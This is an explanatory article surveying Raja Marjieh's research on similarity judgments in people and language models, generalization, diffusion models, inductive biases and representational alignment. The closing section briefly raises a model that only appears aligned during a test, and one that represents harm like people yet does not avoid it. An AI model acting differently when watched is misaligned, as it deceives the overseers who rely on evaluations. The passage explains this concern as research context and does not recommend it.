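The numbers 199 and 200 differ by only 1 but have different digits in all three positions, while 199 and 999 differ in only one digit even though 999 is about five times as large. A model that compared numbers only by value would rate 199 as far more similar to 200 than to 999, and a model that compared them only as strings of digits would do the reverse.

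The researchers fitted each model's ratings $s$ with a weighted sum of both similarities,

$$s = \alpha + \beta\, s_{\text{string}} + \gamma\, s_{\text{number}}.$$

On average, numerical similarity alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, string similarity alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. The separate figures add up to more than 73% because numbers close in value often share digits.

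Next, the researchers told the models how to read the digits by writing the numbers as int(199) or str(199), which in programming languages mark a whole number and a string of characters. Adding string similarity raised the explained share from 65% to 72% with int() and from 41% to 62% with str(). String similarity therefore mattered more with str(), but it still had some influence with int().

The study compared the models with formulas rather than with new human ratings of the same pairs, so it can't show how much shared digits would also sway people. The researchers also averaged the ratings for the two orders of each pair, which makes the matrices symmetric. But Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments break the rules of distance, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), which Marjieh co-wrote, acknowledges.

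The researchers examined Llama-3.1-8b, the smallest of the six models, to see whether the mixture also existed in its internal state. They used probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers in that state, with weights fitted to predict some quantity. They trained one probe to predict edit distance and another to predict numerical distance, using 9,500 pairs, and tested both on 250,000. The numerical-distance probe's output correlated with numerical distance at 0.92 and with edit distance at 0.39. The edit-distance probe's output correlated with edit distance at 0.65 and with numerical distance at 0.53. Llama's internal state therefore contained both kinds of information, partly mixed together. Probes can't show whether the model uses this information in its answers, a question the researchers left to future work.

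The last experiment tested whether the mixture affects practical decisions. In one problem, the target was a compound at 785 parts per million, and the model had to choose the closer of two test tubes, at 685 and 791. The tube at 791 is closer in value, but 685 shares more digits with the target. Across thousands of such problems, Llama-3.1-8b chose the wrong tube 37% of the time with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o's error rates were 0.02% and 0.41%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

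### Analogies and automated discovery

Marjieh's 2026 work with models includes a test of an old theory of analogy. In problems such as "king (A) is to queen (B) as man (C) is to what (D)?", the theory treats words as points in space and the relation between two words as the step from one to the other. Taking the same step from the third word gives the answer, $D = B - A + C$, so the four words form a parallelogram. In 2020 Griffiths and two colleagues found that a simpler rule, choosing a word close to $C$, predicted the full range of people's answers better than the parallelogram rule did.

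In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the theory was wrong or people were not very good at producing analogies. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models, and 390 people rated a selection of the human and model answers from 1 to 7. Five of the six models scored higher than people, but the largest advantage, for GPT-5-mini, was only 0.18 points.

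The models' small lead came from people's weaker answers. The most common answer to a problem accounted for 64% of human responses and 85% of the models'. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people and two did worse. The paper's later title fits these results better than the title of an earlier version, *Parallelograms Strike Back: LLMs Generate Better Analogies than People*, which Princeton University listed among its posters at the 2026 Cognitive Science Society meeting.

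The parallelogram theory helped explain which answers people liked. Models had a larger advantage on problems where their answers came closer to completing the parallelogram, as measured in GloVe, an older set of word embeddings. Their advantage was not larger where their answers were closer to the third word. The effect was modest. Even after the researchers adjusted GloVe to fit parallelograms better, the correlation between its predictions and people's ratings was only 0.24.

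Another project from 2026 uses language models to do the researcher's work. At the same meeting, Daniel Lima Braga, Marjieh and colleagues gave a talk called *Automated Discovery of Psychological Representations using Language Model Agents*. Agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Princeton's list links to an abstract of the talk but not to a full paper, so there is little information yet for judging the method.

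*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system, AutoCog, which proposes theories of cognition and tests them in experiments without human direction. Jacoby and Griffiths are co-authors, but Marjieh is not. Such systems could help propose explanations for similarity judgments, which similarity studies have left to people. In the number study, for example, the researchers had to think of edit distance as a possible explanation for the patterns they saw.

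### Matching ratings and matching structure

A model can give ratings like people's without organising the items in the same way. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, which is not by Marjieh's group, found this pattern in GPT-4's judgments of 240 sentences, including idioms, jokes and slang. Students and models used a scale from 1 to 10 to answer 40 questions about each sentence, such as how sarcastic it was. The researchers compared surface ratings by averaging the answers for each type of sentence and correlating the human and model averages. They compared structure by treating a sentence's 40 ratings as coordinates, measuring the distance between every two sentences, and correlating the human and model distances.

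GPT-4 matched people more closely on surface ratings (0.74 to 0.76, depending on the prompt) than on structure (0.63 to 0.64). Mistral-7B had a larger gap, with almost 0.7 on ratings and 0.49 on structure. Llama-3.2-3B was an exception with one of the prompts, scoring higher on structure (0.49) than on ratings (0.31). Larger models in Google's Gemma series were not consistently closer to people on either measure.

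Part of this gap may come from the measures. A model can misjudge which idioms are funny and still get the average for idioms right, and only the comparison of structure would reveal the mistake. Both measures use the models' answers, so neither shows how a model represents a sentence internally.

Marjieh's studies of colour and pitch compare whole similarity matrices, so they pass the stricter of these two tests. They do not establish whether the models' answers reflect the models' internal representations. GPT-4 often explained its pitch ratings by mentioning octaves and frequency ratios, which it could have learned about from books on music without representing tones as people do.

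The studies that examined models' internal representations had mixed results. In the number study, the probes showed the same mixture of string and quantity as Llama's ratings. In the analogy study, the models' internal representations predicted people's ratings much worse than GloVe did, although the models' answers fitted the parallelogram theory better than people's answers did.

A model's ratings can also be a poor guide to how it performs on another task. String similarity alone explained about 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's number ratings, compared with 11% for Llama-3.1-70b. Yet with three-digit numbers, GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong test tube, while Llama-3.1-70b chose wrongly 11% of the time.

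## Theories of representation and the case for alignment

Psychologists are interested in similarity largely because people use it to decide what to expect of new things. Someone who has eaten a sour berry will be wary of similar-looking berries. In his theoretical work, Marjieh starts with this kind of inference, called generalization, and then examines how a machine could come to generalize as people do.

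### The universal law of generalization

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that generalization from one item to another falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them. Earlier researchers had failed to find such a rule because they described items by their physical properties, according to *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (2022). Shepard instead measured distance in a "psychological space", a map on which similar items lie close together, such as the colour circle. Multidimensional scaling builds this map from a similarity matrix by moving the items until the distances between them fit the ratings.

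Shepard also had an explanation for the curve. An animal that falls ill after eating a berry can infer that harmful berries occupy some region of its psychological space, but doesn't know the region's size or boundaries. Suppose the space is a line and the region has length $L$. If the region is equally likely to lie anywhere that includes the first berry, the chance that it also includes a berry at distance $d$ is $1 - d/L$, or zero if $d$ is greater than $L$. If $L$ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 6, the average chance is 100% at distance 0, 44% at distance 1, 22% at distance 2 and 17% at distance 3. The curve drops steeply and then levels off because only large regions reach distant items. Shepard found that many different assumptions about the regions lead to a nearly exponential curve.

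Most of the evidence for the law had come from small sets of simple items, such as geometric shapes and Morse code signals. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) tested it on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, with 120 images in each set. They took 214,200 similarity ratings from an earlier study and collected 390,819 new judgments of generalization from 2,406 people in the United States. They asked these participants how likely the animal in one picture was to have a certain enzyme if the animal in another had it. The enzyme was fictitious, so nobody could rely on technical knowledge.

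The researchers placed each set of images in a four-dimensional space and fitted several curves to the relation between distance and judgment. The exponential had the form $g(d) = ae^{-bd} + c$. The table gives the share of variation that each curve explained:

| Judgment | Images | Straight line | Exponential | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Animals | 78.4% | 85.4% | 85.8% |
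| Similarity | Fruits | 44.1% | 57.5% | 58.1% |
| Similarity | Vegetables | 50.9% | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| Generalization | Animals | 50.0% | 52.2% | 52.3% |
| Generalization | Fruits | 30.1% | 32.0% | 32.2% |
| Generalization | Vegetables | 18.4% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

The flexible curve could take almost any shape, but it barely improved on the exponential. A quadratic curve did about as well as the exponential and also dropped steeply before levelling off, so the data support the general shape more firmly than the exact formula. The support is also clearer for similarity than for generalization, where the exponential beat a straight line by only about two percentage points. The generalization judgments were noisy. For vegetables, two random halves of the data correlated at only 0.19. Marjieh and colleagues point out that they tested only Americans, using only images and one invented property.

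A good fit doesn't establish Shepard's explanation either. Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, argues for a simpler explanation of the exponential. If a perceptual scale has no natural zero point, adding a constant to every distance should change only the overall size of the generalization pattern, and exponential curves have that property. Frank considers the other details of the existing explanations superfluous.

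### Tversky's objection

The law assumes that a psychological space exists. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, call this assumption highly controversial even for pure tones, because researchers can infer psychological distance only indirectly.

Amos Tversky objected that similarity breaks the rules of distance, and he gave examples. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. Distance also obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour, so two points close to a third must be fairly close to each other. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba was similar to the Soviet Union because both were communist, yet Jamaica and the Soviet Union had little in common. Tversky proposed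 that people instead compare lists of features, and give more weight to the distinctive features of one item than to those of the other.

Robert Nosofsky replied in 1991 that asymmetries can come from a bias towards particular items, for example because they are more prominent, rather than from similarity itself. Joshua Tenenbaum and Griffiths gave a more general reply in 2001. They kept Shepard's idea that people infer which things share a property, but allowed any set of things to be a candidate, such as Caribbean islands or communist countries, not only regions of a space. Cuba can then share one set with Jamaica and another with the Soviet Union without contradiction. Their formula includes a version of Tversky's feature model, and it reduces to Shepard's law when the sets are regions of a space.

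Marjieh's test can't decide whether similarity is symmetric. Before fitting the curves, the researchers combined the two directions of each generalization judgment with a formula of Shepard's,

$$s_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{ij}\,p_{ji}}{p_{ii}\,p_{jj}}},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the strength of generalization from image $i$ to image $j$. If one direction scored 0.8 and the other 0.5, and both images had self-scores of 1, the result would be 0.63 for both directions. Any asymmetry in people's answers therefore disappeared before the analysis.

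### Diffusion models and chains of people

Diffusion models are now the basis of leading generators of images, audio and video, according to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026). In training, a program adds a little random noise to a picture repeatedly until no trace of it remains, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise.

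Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Diffusion as Serial Reproduction*, showed that this process has nearly the same mathematical structure as serial reproduction. In one of Bartlett's chains, which Xu and Griffiths (2010) describe, an Egyptian hieroglyph that looked like an owl eventually became a cat. Each person's memory adds noise to the picture, and each person then removes noise by guessing what the picture showed. If $\hat{x}$ is the noisy memory and $\pi(x)$ is the person's prior expectation of seeing picture $x$, the reproduction is a sample from

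$$p(x \mid \hat{x}) \propto p(\hat{x} \mid x)\,\pi(x).$$

Surprisingly, the amount and type of noise don't affect where such chains end up. Suppose everyone expects cats 80% of the time and owls 20%. If people remember the animal correctly 90% of the time, an owl turns into a cat in 37% of reproductions and a cat turns into an owl in 9%. If they remember correctly only 60% of the time, the figures rise to 78% and 19%. In both cases, the changes in the two directions cancel out when the collection is 80% cats and 20% owls, so both chains settle at that mix, but they reach it faster when memory is poorer.

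An ideal diffusion model does the same calculation at each step. At step $t$, it starts from a noisy picture $x_t$ and samples a slightly cleaner one from

$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) \propto q(x_t \mid x_{t-1})\,q(x_{t-1}),$$

where $q(x_t \mid x_{t-1})$ describes how the training program adds noise. The prior $q(x_{t-1})$ is the distribution of training pictures with that step's amount of noise. It changes from step to step, whereas people in a chain share one fixed prior. The model's output therefore matches the training pictures only if neighbouring priors are nearly the same, which requires the program to add noise gradually.

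The analogy predicts that a diffusion model should work with many types of noise, as long as the steps are small. Other researchers had found that unusual types of noise work, which was puzzling because much of the existing theory assumed bell-shaped Gaussian noise. Marjieh and colleagues checked the prediction by exact calculation on a spiral of points in a grid of 1,681 cells. The process recovered the spiral with Gaussian noise, noise that smeared points diagonally, and noise that replaced points at random. With more steps, the error fell and then levelled off.

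They also trained neural networks on four sets of small images, using 50 to 500 steps. More steps generally gave better pictures, up to a point. Because these networks used only Gaussian noise, they could test whether small steps were needed but not whether other types of noise would work. The analogy also doesn't imply that diffusion models share human expectations, because the models' priors come from the training pictures.

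### Training models to share human biases

An inductive bias is a tendency to favour some patterns over others before seeing much evidence. People have strong inductive biases, which help them learn from few examples. Marjieh has worked on two ways to give neural networks these biases.

In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases*, AI agents played a game on 4×4 boards, uncovering tiles one at a time to find all the red ones while uncovering as few white ones as possible. The human boards came from Gibbs Sampling with People and so reflected human expectations. A neural network generated the control boards, which had similar statistics. People did better on the human boards, but an agent trained only on human boards did better on the control boards, so it had learned something different from what people know.

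The researchers then trained the agents to also predict an embedding of a description of the whole board. With descriptions written by people, the agents improved on human boards and got worse on control boards, so that, like people, they did better on the human boards. With mechanical descriptions, which listed the row and column of every red tile, the agents improved on both kinds of board but still did better on the controls. People's descriptions were shorter on average and used ideas such as lines and letter shapes, so the researchers concluded that abstraction explained the different results.

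They found a similar pattern with computer programs that draw the boards. When the embeddings came from a system that had built up a library of reusable routines, agents that predicted them did significantly better on human boards than on controls. Without the library, the difference was in the same direction but not significant ($p = 0.11$), which is weak evidence that the library itself mattered. The method is also limited in practice because descriptions become expensive for larger worlds and someone has to design a basic programming language for each new domain.

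Marjieh, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aligned Representations with Contrastive Learning and Generative Similarity*, replaced descriptions with a mathematical definition of similarity that builds on work by Charles Kemp and colleagues in 2005. Two items are similar if they probably came from the same process:

$$s(x_1, x_2) = \frac{\int p(x_1 \mid \theta)\,p(x_2 \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int p(x_1 \mid \theta_1)\,p(\theta_1)\,d\theta_1 \int p(x_2 \mid \theta_2)\,p(\theta_2)\,d\theta_2}.$$

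Here $\theta$ is a process that could have produced the items, and $p(\theta)$ is its prior probability. The numerator is the probability of getting both items from one process, and the denominator is the probability of getting them from two processes chosen separately. For example, take two bags of red and white marbles, one 90% red and the other 10% red, that are equally likely to be chosen. Drawing two red marbles has a probability of 0.41 if both come from the same bag and 0.25 if a bag is chosen separately for each, so their similarity is 0.41/0.25 = 1.64. For a red and a white marble, the similarity is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36.

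The researchers trained networks to place items with high generative similarity close together. They first tested this on a known difference between people and monkeys. When people look for the odd one out among six four-sided shapes, they make fewer mistakes with regular shapes such as squares, while regularity makes no difference to monkeys. After training with generative similarity, an image network's errors rose with irregularity as people's do (a correlation of 0.88 across 11 shapes). The correlations were not significant after ordinary training to classify the shapes (0.47) or after SimCLR (0.25), a method that treats altered copies of an image as similar. The SimCLR network was nonetheless the most accurate, and more accurate than people.

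The training signal for this test counted features such as right angles and equal sides, which the test also measured. The result therefore shows that researchers can give a network a bias they already understand, not that the network discovered the bias itself. A second test used Euclid-style constructions with lines and circles. A network trained on 30 concepts did better on seven new ones than two comparison networks, but worse than people. In a third test, on photographs, generative similarity predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the alternatives did. Marjieh and colleagues say the main limitation is that researchers must specify a process that generates the data.

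### The representational alignment framework

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Marjieh co-wrote, proposes a common vocabulary for this kind of work. It defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. The systems can be people, animals, brains or AI models.

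The framework divides a study into five parts. In the comparison of people with GPT-4 on colours, the data are the colours, the systems are people and GPT-4, and the measurements are their ratings. The similarity matrices serve as the inferred representations (the survey's term is "embeddings", used more broadly than elsewhere in this field), and the alignment function is the correlation between the matrices.

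Researchers use these parts for three aims. They can measure alignment, as in the colour study, or increase it by changing one of the systems, as with generative similarity. They can also bridge two representations by translating them into a shared space, for example to combine brain scans from different people.

The choice of alignment function can determine the result. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system in which 99% of neurons encode signal A and 1% encode signal B, and another with the proportions reversed. A regression, which tests whether the contents of one system can predict those of the other, would rate the two as identical, while a comparison of similarity matrices would rate them as very different. Both results are correct, but the methods measure different things, so the survey recommends using several measures where possible.

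In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) found a U-shaped relation between a model's alignment with people and how well it learns from a few examples. Models with very high or very low alignment learned well and those in between did worse, so greater alignment doesn't always make a model better.

### Scores that rise with model size

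Many researchers had concluded that AI models' representations become more alike as the models grow, even when one model handles images and another handles text. This idea is known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some common measures of this similarity give larger models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated.

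When embeddings have many values and there are few test items, some patterns match by chance. For a widely used measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA), the chance score grows roughly in proportion to the number of values in each embedding (its width) divided by the number of items. Depth, the number of layers in a model, can also inflate scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. The best of many chance scores tends to be high.

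Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the items of one model, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and calculating the score again. They repeat this many times to find a threshold $\tau$ that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

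A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. If the researchers report the best match between layers, they also take the best match in every shuffle.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. It stayed near 0.85 for a measure based only on whether two models agree on each item's ten nearest neighbours. So more capable models increasingly place the same items close together, but there is little evidence that they agree on the distances or the overall layout. A later study, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), likewise warns that a rise in one score doesn't mean representations are converging in every respect.

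This research compares models with models, so it doesn't overturn Marjieh's results on people. His colour and pitch studies correlate ratings with ratings, a calculation that doesn't involve width or depth. The criticism matters more for studies that compare people with a model's embeddings, especially if the researchers search many layers for the best match.

### Shared representations and human values

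In AI safety, "alignment" usually means value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Representational alignment concerns whether a system represents things as people do, which does not ensure that it acts on their values. A swindler may understand honesty as the victims do and still cheat them, and an AI model could likewise represent harm as people do without trying to avoid it.

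Behaviour alone doesn't reveal a system's representations either. The survey gives the example of two sorting algorithms that work differently but produce the same list. For the same reason, it argues that checking a model's outputs is not enough to predict whether the model will remain aligned with people or only appears aligned during a test. It suggests that human-like representations could help, at least as a basis for more targeted methods. One such method finds the part of a model's internal state that relates to honesty and changes it to make honest answers more likely.

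*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) cautions that checking all of a model's possible internal states becomes far harder as models grow, that methods for doing so mostly detect concepts researchers already know, and that the concepts they measure may have little bearing on what the model does.

Marjieh's published views on alignment appear in co-authored papers. The survey has 33 authors, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks about value alignment. The generative similarity paper, to which he and Kumar contributed equally, is closer to a personal position. It presents models of human cognition as a way to align machines with people when human judgments are too expensive to collect, and proposes extending the approach to logical and causal reasoning in language models. None of the titles in Marjieh's *Papers* list, which runs to 2025, is about AI risk or governance.
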